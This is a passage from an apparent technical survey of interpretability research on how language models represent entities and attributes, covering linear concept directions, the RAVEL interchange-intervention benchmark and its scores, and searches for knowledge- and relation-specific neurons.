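In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues extended this method to hierarchies. They built trees for locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which each entry has one parent. Lionel Messi, for example, is a soccer player, and a soccer player is an athlete. The lowest level had almost 28,000 entries for locations but only 224 for persons. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and for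 each model kept only the links that it identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

Sakata and colleagues estimated a separate map, W, for every domain and every step in the tree, so the step from person to occupation had a different W from the step from occupation to broader group. Each W was the average Jacobian over eight examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map ran from layer 12 to layer 21, and its inverse kept 160 of 4,096 dimensions. They tested the maps on branches not used to estimate them. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the direction for "part of Japan" came from a map estimated only on places outside Asia.

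Accuracy is the share of entries for which the correct parent's direction had the largest dot product. Causality is the share for which the edit made a chosen new parent more probable than the old one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns come from multiple-choice prompts, and the third from a second run with plain sentences such as "X is a". The last two columns give the causality of directions made by averaging.

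| Domain | Accuracy | Causality | Causality, plain sentences | Averaging | Averaging, plain sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The directions from the maps beat the averages everywhere in this model, but the prompt mattered about as much as the method. For persons, the effect of averaging rose from almost none to 70% when only the wording around the name changed, so a low score may reflect the prompt rather than the model. On a set of entries that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 for accuracy on organisms but 0.12 for causality, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that its predictions may rely on nonlinear information.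 With plain sentences, its causality on organisms was 0.47. Averaging also did slightly better than the maps for Qwen3 14B on organisms and locations.

Sakata and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions that the inverse keeps. Both scores were highest at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose vectors have between 3,072 and 5,120. All the categories of a domain together need this many dimensions, but each category is still a single direction. The results for different levels of a hierarchy were sometimes inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors correctly gave "cetacean" for the dolphin, but "fish" at the next step. For Leping, a city in China, they gave India as the country and then, correctly, Eastern Asia and Asia.

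Results for single entities varied too. Adding "soccer player" and subtracting "baseball player" changed the model's prediction for Hank Aaron to soccer player, but the equivalent edit failed to change its prediction for LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player. Two cases can't show why, but one possibility is that the edit changes only the last token of a name, while attention can still draw on the unedited tokens before it. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why their own edits failed in later layers, where even replacing the subject's whole vector with another subject's stopped working.

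### Why decoding a category does not show that the model uses it

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each name: whether it belongs to a musical group, and how strongly it is associated with albums and tours. Both are +1 for bands and −1 for football clubs, but the later layers use only the first to complete "The Beatles are a". A classifier that reads only the second number sorts every name correctly, yet changing that number from +1 to −1 for the Beatles has no effect on the answer. No amount of data about bands and clubs would reveal that the classifier reads a number the later layers don't use here, because the two numbers always agree.

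The Jacobian does distinguish them. Changing the second number doesn't change the output, so its slope is zero, and a direction derived from W contains none of it. This plausibly explains why directions from inverted maps change answers more reliably than those from classifiers. But the slopes are averages over only a few examples, so they can miss directions that matter for other entities.

When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map in one domain and used it in another, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. A direction can decode a category with only partial overlap, because it just has to match members better than rival directions do, but to change the answer it has to contain what the later layers use. Sakata and colleagues also compared the parts of the subject's vector to which each map responds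 and found that they overlapped less between domains than within one. Christ and colleagues found that maps carry over between relations, but that finding was about decoding alone, so it doesn't show that the same direction could be used to edit both the country of a food and the country of a band.

A model can also encode the right answer and output a different one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a false statement, such as one that said twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital. The model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Their linear maps, applied to the model's representation of the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

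*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two common checks against overinterpreting a probe's results. In a control task, researchers assign random labels to words and test whether the probe learns them as well as the real ones, which would mean that it memorises words. This tests the probe but not the model. In a removal test, they delete the decoded direction from the model's vectors and measure how much performance drops.

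*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed removal test, on probes for behavioural states rather than entities. It split each probe into sparse-autoencoder features and separated those that the model's output was also sensitive to from those that mattered only to the probe. Switching off the shared features changed the output far more often than switching off the same number of probe-only or random features. Many of the features a probe relies on can therefore be irrelevant to the model's output, even when others in the same probe are causal.

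### Directions shared by different kinds of entity

Some directions apply to films and cities alike. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that separate entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then went through the features of sparse autoencoders and calculated for each one

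separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

For unknown-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. The selected feature was the one whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, which rules out features that work only for one type, such as players.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature on an invented "Turquoise Submarine". The same pair separated the film *12 Angry Men* from a made-up *20 Angry Men*. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of the model, it refused to answer almost all questions about each of the four kinds of entity, including where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity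 direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model made up a birth date for a nonexistent player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The pushes were large, about twice the length of the vector, compared with roughly a tenth in Chanin and colleagues' edits. Ten random features pushed at the same strength served as a control, so size alone doesn't explain the near-total refusal. The unknown-entity direction works partly by reducing later layers' attention to the entity's name, which they normally use to retrieve its attributes. For editing, this means that the Beatles share a causally active direction with Paris and every other well-known entity, whatever its category.

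Attributes can also share directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each from ten pairs of opposites, and compared them with 1,750 people's ratings of 360 words. If the axes had been perpendicular, any three dimensions would have accounted for about 9% of their variance. The leading three accounted for more than 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. The closer two axes were in the model, the more strongly the human ratings on those scales were correlated.

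Kozlowski and Boutyline then pushed a word along one axis and asked the model to rate it on the others. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of axes, this spillover between attributes of a single word grew with the axes' cosine similarity. Both the spillover and the effect on the intended axis were much smaller in the 70B model, so the larger model is probably less sensitive to such pushes in general rather than better at keeping attributes separate.

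All of these methods approximate a category or an attribute as one fixed direction. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, gave models about 1,000 English words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about things such as the words' category or the feelings they evoke. They measured how each word's vector moved between prompts. The leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in this movement, whereas it would explain all of it if a prompt added the same vector to every word. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones.

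Hu, Niu and Varma could, however, partly predict how a word would move in Llama, Mistral or Gemma models from which other words moved like it in Qwen2.5-7B. The words were also arranged similarly in most pairs of models. These arrangements were more like each other than like those in static word vectors such as word2vec, so the simple word co-occurrence behind such vectors doesn't account for all of the similarity. The researchers tested ordinary vocabulary, not names of bands or people. If names behave the same way, a direction for "musical group" estimated from one prompt will fit some bands better than others in the next, which may partly explain why Sakata and colleagues' causality scores changed so much with the wording.

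## Swapping one attribute inside the model

Hernandez, Chanin, Sakata and their colleagues counted an edit as a success if it changed the intended answer, whatever it did to the model's other answers about the same entity. By that standard, an edit that moves Paris to Asia succeeds even if the model also gives Japanese as the language of Paris. To test whether a model keeps two attributes separate, researchers have to change one and then ask about the other.

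### Paris with part of Tokyo's vector

The standard tool for swapping one attribute is the interchange intervention, which copies part of a vector from one run of the model into another. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with two cities. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the vector at the last token of "Tokyo". They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and, at the same layer, overwrite part of the vector for Paris with the matching part of the vector for Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", the copied part controls the continent. They then make the same swap on "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the copied part controls the continent without controlling the language.

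The copied part is a subspace, and the swap follows a short formula:

h′ = h + QQᵀ(h_source − h)

Here h is the vector for Paris and h_source is the vector for Tokyo. The k columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying the difference between the two city vectors by Qᵀ measures how far it points along each of these directions, and multiplying by Q turns the k numbers back into a full vector. The edited vector matches Tokyo's inside the subspace and Paris's in every direction perpendicular to it. If k equals the number of dimensions of h, the formula replaces the whole vector with Tokyo's.

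A swap can change more than the intended attribute. Suppose a vector had only two coordinates, one for the continent (+1 for Europe, −1 for Asia) and one for the language (+1 for French, −1 for Japanese). Paris is then (1, 1) and Tokyo is (−1, −1). Copying Tokyo's component into Paris along the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), an Asian city whose people speak French. Copying it along the diagonal, with Q = (1, 1)/√2, gives (−1, −1), which is Tokyo. Both swaps change the continent, so we have to test the language as well to find that the diagonal is the wrong choice.

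The formula uses only the difference between the two vectors, so anything they have in common cancels out. Paris and Tokyo are both cities, and if the "city" direction is equally strong in both vectors, the swap leaves it unchanged. Likewise, giving the Beatles the country of the Rolling Stones should change nothing, because both bands are British. Interchange interventions therefore test whether one entity's attributes are entangled with each other. Because they change activations rather than weights, they can't show whether a weight edit to one band also affects another.

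### The RAVEL benchmark

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, turns this test into a score. It covers 23 attributes of five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | 3,552 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
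| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

There are no musical groups, so anything RAVEL suggests about bands is by analogy.

The prompts are a mix of plain sentences and fragments of structured data, such as a list of cities and their countries with the last country missing. The source prompt can be one of these or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the entity. Huang and colleagues first select the entities and prompts on which the model does best, because a swap is hard to interpret if the model didn't know the original answer. For Meta's Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, on which the model was right 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of entity.

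They then calculate three scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source entity's value for the target attribute (Asia for Paris).
- Iso, for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the original value for some other attribute (French for Paris).
- Disentangle is the average of the two.

The overall score averages Disentangle over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types. Each method uses training examples to learn which subspace to copy. The Entity split tests the method on entities absent from training, and the Context split tests it on new prompts.

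Iso penalises every side effect of a swap, including those that should follow from it. A swap that moves Paris to Japan scores lower if the model then places Paris in Asia, even though Japan is in Asia. The strict definition of knowledge editing has the same drawback.

### How each method chooses what to copy

The methods Huang and colleagues compared all act on the residual stream at the last token of the name, but they differ in how they choose the subspace.

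Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the entities' vectors vary most. PCA does not link these components to attributes, so Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components. A penalty pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, and they swap the components that keep a large weight. They also train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, and select its features in the same way. An autoencoder reproduces a vector only approximately, so some of the change in the model's output can come from the reconstruction error instead of the swap.

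A third method uses an erasure-based probe to look for the subspace whose removal most reduces a linear classifier's ability to predict the attribute. The edit then copies that subspace.

The remaining methods are trained on the swaps themselves. A neuron mask learns which of the vector's 4,096 coordinates to copy so that the model gives the source entity's answer. (Huang and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are entries in the residual stream, not units of an MLP layer.) Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the columns of Q directly, so its subspace can lie at any angle to the coordinates. DAS should have the advantage if properties are directions that don't line up with single coordinates.

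Both of these train only on the target attribute, so nothing stops them from choosing the diagonal in the two-coordinate example. The multi-task versions add a second term to the training objective:

loss = error on the target attribute + average error on the other attributes

In the second term, the correct answer is the one the model gave before the swap. The diagonal now does badly in training because it changes the model's answer about the language of Paris. The multi-task version of DAS is called MDAS.

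### Scores on Llama2-7B

These were the Disentangle scores in 2024, as percentages:

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
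| Multi-task learned subspace (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole vector does not separate one attribute from the others. If the swap worked perfectly, Paris would become Tokyo in every respect, so Cause would be 100 and Iso about 0, for an average of 50. The actual score of 40.5 is lower, probably because Huang and colleagues replaced the vector only at the last token of the name, and attention can still draw on the other tokens.

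Making no swap gives a Disentangle score of roughly 48, because Cause is about 0 and Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy, which averages about 95%. On unseen entities, the sparse autoencoder and the probe barely improved on this baseline, and MDAS got less than a quarter of the way from 48 to 100.

Some individual results also look better than they are. For the language of a city, the sparse autoencoder had an Iso of 91.8 but a Cause of 5.0, so its swaps rarely changed the answer. MDAS scored 49.5 on verbs even though its Cause was only 8.8. The past-tense subspace it learned from some verbs worked on other verbs only 1.2% of the time, and its birth-year subspace worked on unseen laureates only 2.0% of the time. Nearly every verb has its own past tense, so the past tense resembles a person's parents or a company's chief executive, attributes on which Hernandez and colleagues' linear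 maps failed.

The probe results are another case where a model's vectors contain information that a swap fails to control. At layer 7, a linear classifier identified the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy. At layer 16, swapping the continent subspace found by the erasure method changed the answer only 21% of the time.

Copying more dimensions of the vector generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. MDAS could score well with about 4% of the 4,096 dimensions, although for most attributes DAS and MDAS did best with 512 or 2,048. An attribute therefore takes up far more than one direction, as expected, since an attribute such as country has many values and each may need its own direction.

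### Which attributes came apart

The results for cities show what multi-task training gains and what it costs. These are the scores on unseen cities, rounded to whole numbers:

| Attribute | Distinct values | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 158 | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 159 | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| Continent | 6 | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
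| Time zone | 267 | 74 | 71 | 62 | 93 |
| Latitude | 122 | 63 | 53 | 48 | 91 |
| Longitude | 317 | 57 | 50 | 46 | 93 |

Plain DAS changed a city's country 84% of the time but kept the other attributes only 30% of the time. MDAS, which adds extra training, kept them 83% of the time but changed the country less often. The extra training had the same tradeoff for every attribute.

An average Iso of 83 can hide a serious failure on one attribute. The average covers five other attributes, so if all the errors fell on language, swapping the country would change the language about 86% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the attributes in pairs. Country and language were hard to separate even with MDAS, as were latitude and longitude. Swapping one member of either pair also tended to change the other, but language and continent could be separated.

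With plain DAS, swapping almost any city attribute also affected the continent and time zone, and swapping the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly because many time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with a continent. MDAS removed most of this overlap.

Separation also depended on the layer. In the early layers of Llama2-7B, the subspace that MDAS found for country didn't carry over to unseen cities, so Cause was low. From layer 8, Cause was fairly high, but Iso started at only about 0.5 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. An intervention in an early layer may therefore have more side effects than the same intervention halfway through the model.

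### What a failure to separate means

If every swap that changes the country also changes the language, the method may have missed a subspace that would work, or the model may not represent the two attributes separately, in which case no such subspace exists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a perfect score on both Cause and Iso.

The paper's best evidence for the second explanation is that the probe, both neuron masks and both learned subspaces had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. If the weaknesses of individual methods were to blame, the difficult pairs should vary more. The MDAS results also weaken one version of the first explanation, which is that a method trained only on Cause may be unable to tell a country subspace from one that mixes country and language, because cities in different countries usually have different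 languages too. MDAS was trained on language questions as well and still failed to separate the two.

I think this favours the second explanation, but the five results are not fully independent, because every method copied a linear subspace (a set of coordinates also counts as one) from a single token at a single layer. If the model separated country and language nonlinearly, or spread them over several tokens, all five methods would fail.

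The two pairs may also be difficult for different reasons. For country and language, the vector might store both in the same directions, or it might store only the country, and later layers compute the language from it. In the second case, no swap can change the country and keep the language, and changing both is arguably the right behaviour. Latitude and longitude are much less closely related as facts, but their answers are the same kind of number, so the shared part may have more to do with producing a coordinate than with the city. There may also have been little information about either coordinate for a linear method to find, since linear classifiers at layer 7 got the latitude of unseen cities right only 18% of the time and the longitude 13%.

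A high Cause score shows that the copied values affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses the edited subspace to represent the attribute. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a subspace can change a model's output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it supposedly represents.

### Searching over tokens as well as directions

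One way to test whether weak methods were to blame is to relax their assumptions. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the restriction to a fixed token and trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces the settings for another procedure. Given a description such as "the country of a city", the hypernetwork chooses which tokens to read from and write to, and constructs a 128-dimensional subspace.

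On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each entity type, and 80.7 with a single hypernetwork for all five. MDAS, which still used the last token of the name, scored 76.0. It had scored 60.1 on Llama2-7B, so differences between models and test conditions can matter as much as differences between methods. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8 with MDAS to 70.8 with HyperDAS, and Iso rose from 77.9 to 93.9. At least in this model, then, some of the apparent entanglement was due to the limitations of MDAS.

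HyperDAS still produced very similar settings for latitude and longitude, whereas its settings for most other city attributes formed more distinct clusters. This fits with the earlier failures, although the written descriptions of latitude and longitude are presumably similar too, which could push the hypernetwork towards similar subspaces. Both HyperDAS and MDAS worked best at around layer 15, close to the best layer in Llama2-7B.

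A more powerful search has more ways to score well without finding the right subspace. If the hypernetwork had access to the full prompt, it could skip the swap when the prompt asked about language and the target was country, and so get a perfect Iso score without finding a country subspace. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that mentions the attribute. They also found that three versions trained on occupations all scored about 94 when they could blend the vectors of several tokens. One of them failed completely when each token could receive values from only one other token, so its high score had come from the blending.

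Sun and colleagues argue that if a method has located an attribute, it should read and write it in the same place. To encourage this, they built a symmetric version of HyperDAS, which averaged 76.9, barely above MDAS. For cities it scored slightly higher than the unrestricted version (83.9 against 82.4), so the improvement there doesn't depend on reading and writing at different tokens. For verbs it scored much lower (62.6 against 96.0). For three-token city names, the unrestricted version usually read from the last token but wrote to the one before it.

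### Current scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a broader collection of tests from 2025, includes a smaller version of RAVEL with only the country, continent and language of cities. Its score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer, whether that answer should change or stay the same. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the Disentangle scores above. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on this benchmark. For Llama-3.1 8B, the scores at each method's best layer were:

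| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neuron mask | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with an added nonlinear network | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |

The last two rows come from a single team and appear to be the highest published scores on this version as of late 2026. HyperDAS's 84.7 appears to be the highest on the original RAVEL scoring. Country gained 15 points over DAS and language gained 9, which again suggests that methods using plain linear subspaces underestimate how well a model separates attributes.

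How much we can learn about the model from these gains is less certain. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method can be flexible enough to find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, and they call for more controls. The simpler of the two new methods did as well as the more flexible one, so the extra flexibility probably didn't produce the gains. Continent still scored highest with every method, which fits the finding that country and language are harder to separate. But continent may also be an easier target because there are only six possible continents for a city, compared with about 160 countries or languages.

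Sparse autoencoders have improved since 2024. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing them, adapts RAVEL by training a mask to decide which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. On this version, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of about 0.6 and an Iso score of about 0.65. The Cause score is roughly double that of other autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. The two scores average about 0.63, well above the 0.5 or so that a method can get by doing nothing.

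In other work from 2026, Muratore and Mathis only list the possible answers and state which prompt should determine the result, whereas DAS needs a correct answer for every swap. The target comes from the model's own probabilities for the listed answers. If the prompt asks about the attribute that the swap should change, the target is the model's answer for the source entity. Otherwise, it is the model's answer before the swap. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, their method performed about as well as supervised methods with equal data and training.

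Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, question whether one subspace should serve for every entity. Their method learns from ordinary, unlabelled text to divide a model's activation space into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and its own ten directions, which describe how vectors vary within it. The method beat the neuron mask on five of the eight RAVEL and multiple-choice tasks in the benchmark and was often competitive with DAS. If the directions for an attribute do vary from region to region, a single Q for all cities would be a compromise. Some of the remaining side effects could then come from using the same subspace everywhere, even where the model represents the attributes separately.

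## Searching for the neurons of one attribute

On the RAVEL benchmark, masks over single coordinates scored lower than learned subspaces. Even if an attribute such as genre has a direction of its own, there may be no list of neurons for it. Such a list would be more convenient than a subspace, because someone could change the genre of the Beatles by adjusting the genre neurons and leaving the others alone.

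Take a layer of four neurons whose activities represent two properties along these directions:

musical group = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

rock = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

A negative amount of "rock" stands for jazz. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the layer can represent the two properties independently. Four entities then look like this:

| Entity | Musical group | Rock | Activities of neurons 1 to 4 |
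| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the Beatles | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| the Miles Davis Quintet | 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| a folk trio | 1 | 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| a rock critic | 0 | 1 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |

Every neuron is involved in both properties. Silencing neuron 1 (setting its activity to zero) changes the activities for the Beatles to (0, 1, 0, 0) and lowers the strengths of "musical group" and "rock" from 1 to ½. Silencing neuron 2 as well removes both properties. Neurons 3 and 4 are already at zero, so no choice of neurons to silence removes "rock" and keeps "musical group". Changing the genre alone requires subtracting the whole rock direction, which lowers neurons 1 and 2 to ½ and raises neurons 3 and 4 to ½.

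The cause is that the directions don't line up with the neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron example, and not superposition. Single neurons can also look more specialised than they are. Neuron 1 is fully active on the Beatles and inactive on the quintet, so anyone who tested it on only these two groups would take it for a rock neuron.

### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

The best-known search for the neurons behind a fact comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). It used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and prompts such as "Paris is the capital of ___". For this prompt, the search works as follows:

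1. Run the model and record the activity w̄ of each MLP neuron.
2. Set one neuron to a fraction of w̄, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and measure the slope, which is how fast the probability of "France" changes with that neuron's activity. Repeat this in about 20 equal steps from near zero up to w̄.
3. Average the slopes and multiply by w̄ to get the neuron's score.
4. Keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score.
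5. Repeat with other phrasings of the same fact, and keep the neurons that turn up for at least 70% of them. Adjust the 70% until two to five neurons remain.

In symbols, with m steps:

score = w̄ × (1/m) × [slope at w̄/m + slope at 2w̄/m + … + slope at w̄]

With many small steps, this sum approaches the probability of "France" at the neuron's normal activity minus its probability when that neuron is set to zero, so the score estimates how much silencing that one neuron would lower the probability. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* reported that silencing the selected neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact and amplifying them strengthened it. The paper did not establish how the neurons interact.

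A neuron can affect the answer for many reasons. It might help to represent Paris, or capital cities in general, or it might raise the probability of the word "France" in any context. Step 5 removes neurons that depend on one phrasing, but it can't remove neurons that help to represent the subject or category, or that promote the answer, because all the phrasings share these.

Suppose the probability of the answer "rock" depends only on the strength of the rock direction in the four-neuron layer. For the Beatles, neurons 1 and 2 then get equal scores. Neurons 3 and 4 get zero, because each score is multiplied by the neuron's activity, and theirs is zero. The search therefore finds only half of the neurons that an edit would have to adjust to change the genre alone, and silencing those two also removes "musical group".

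### Neurons for answer words

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, measured how selective such neurons are in Llama-2-7B. They used multiple-choice questions from six school subjects and another set in six languages. For each question, they found the relevant neurons and either doubled their activity or silenced them. They then divided the average change in the probability of the right answer on the original questions by the average change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that changing the neurons affects unrelated questions as much as the original ones.

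| Neurons | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, silenced | Languages, doubled | Languages, silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge-neuron search | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Search with widely shared neurons filtered out | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On school subjects, the plain search found neurons that were no more specific to their own questions than to others. The last row shows the improvement after Chen and colleagues added two steps. They gave a neuron less weight the more questions it turned up for, then dropped any neuron that turned up for more than 30% of the questions. The dropped neurons included one that promoted the names of months, one that promoted words such as "and" and "to", and two that promoted the option letters B and C.

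The option letters are partly a product of the multiple-choice test, where the letter is the answer. But other prompts have answer words too, so a search for the neurons behind the Beatles' genre could equally return neurons that promote the word "rock". The model must also produce that word when asked for the Rolling Stones' genre.

Even after filtering, the neurons for any two school subjects overlapped by 35% to 49%, with the largest overlap between biology and geography. For languages, the overlap was 2% to 13%. The filtered neurons also gave only weak control over answers. On the school subjects, doubling their activations changed whether the model answered correctly in 12.6% of cases, and silencing them did so in 18.2%. For neurons from the plain search, the figures were 1.4% and 3.8%.

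### The same search finds grammar

If the search picks out stored facts, it shouldn't work equally well on things that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to grammatical number in BERT, using sentences whose noun requires a singular ("this", "that") or plural ("these", "those") determiner. For plural nouns, the search returned the same neuron in layer 9 every time. A neuron in layer 10 appeared in 93% of cases with "this" and 75% with "that", and never for plurals.

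Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including words outside the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron's effect therefore seems to reflect which words tend to appear together rather than the rule of grammar.

Niu and colleagues found that grammar and facts were about equally concentrated in a few neurons, and that both kinds of neuron were in the top layers. Changing these neurons had little effect on the model's choices in either case. Silencing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of its choices between pairs such as "that" and "those". For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing through knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

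They conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The experiments support only the narrower claim that this search can't distinguish a fact from a strong habit of wording. A fact such as the Beatles' genre is also a regularity in text, and the co-occurrence theory described earlier derives category directions from such regularities.

The effect of a weight edit can also depend on wording. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital.

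### Neurons for a relation

Researchers can also search for the neurons behind a relation, such as "this company's chief executive is", rather than a single fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for 12 relations in two sizes of Llama-2, using facts that Hernandez and colleagues had collected for their linear maps. They averaged each neuron's activity over the tokens of a prompt and measured how well this average alone separated prompts about the relation from four times as many prompts about other relations. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons that separated the prompts best. That is about 0.4% of the 835,584 neurons they counted in the 7B model, which include the gates and output coordinates of each MLP layer.

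Liu and colleagues then silenced these neurons and asked questions about 50 facts whose subjects were not used in the search. Accuracy fell for most relations, whereas silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. They infer that the neurons are tied to the relation itself and not to particular entities. The search and test prompts shared the same templates, though, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording. But accuracy also fell for most relations when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, which wording alone would hardly explain.

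The sets for different relations overlapped. Two independent sets would share about 11 neurons (3,000 × 3,000 / 835,584). The sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053, possibly because the prompts for both were largely about the same people. The sets for a person's occupation and their position in a sport shared 297, although the people in the prompts were almost all different. Relations that start from the same kind of subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, also shared many neurons, as did relations that lead to the same kind of answer, such as a company's chief executive and a person's father.

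Liu and colleagues suspected that these overlaps came from the categories on either side of a relation. They repeated the search in the 13B model for 11 categories, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a" that name an entity but say little about the relation. The neurons for "company" overlapped clearly with those for a company's chief executive, and the neurons for "landmark" with those for a landmark's continent. A search for one attribute therefore also returns neurons that belong to the category. But most neurons appeared only in a category's set or only in a relation's set, and "person" had little in common with relations such as a person's mother, perhaps because the category is so broad.

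The number of neurons two relations share doesn't predict how much silencing one relation's neurons will harm the other. Silencing the chief-executive neurons slightly improved both models' accuracy on headquarters. Silencing the neurons for a star's constellation made both models worse at naming a landmark's continent, even though the two relations have quite different subjects, perhaps because both involve location. Silencing the neurons for a landmark's country helped the 7B model name the landmark's continent but made the 13B model worse at it. The side effects therefore vary between two models of the same family, and a list of neurons from one model can't be relied on for the other.

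The number of neurons that matter also varies. Silencing 50 neurons cut the 7B model's accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while it still named about 20% of occupations correctly after losing 50,000. Liu and colleagues also tested 103 facts that the model got right with 1,000 neurons silenced and wrong with 3,000. When they silenced only the additional 2,000, the model got 25 of these facts wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups were silenced. Any method that scores neurons one at a time will therefore give a low score to a neuron that helps to store a fact if other neurons can make up for its loss.

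### One neuron for one entity

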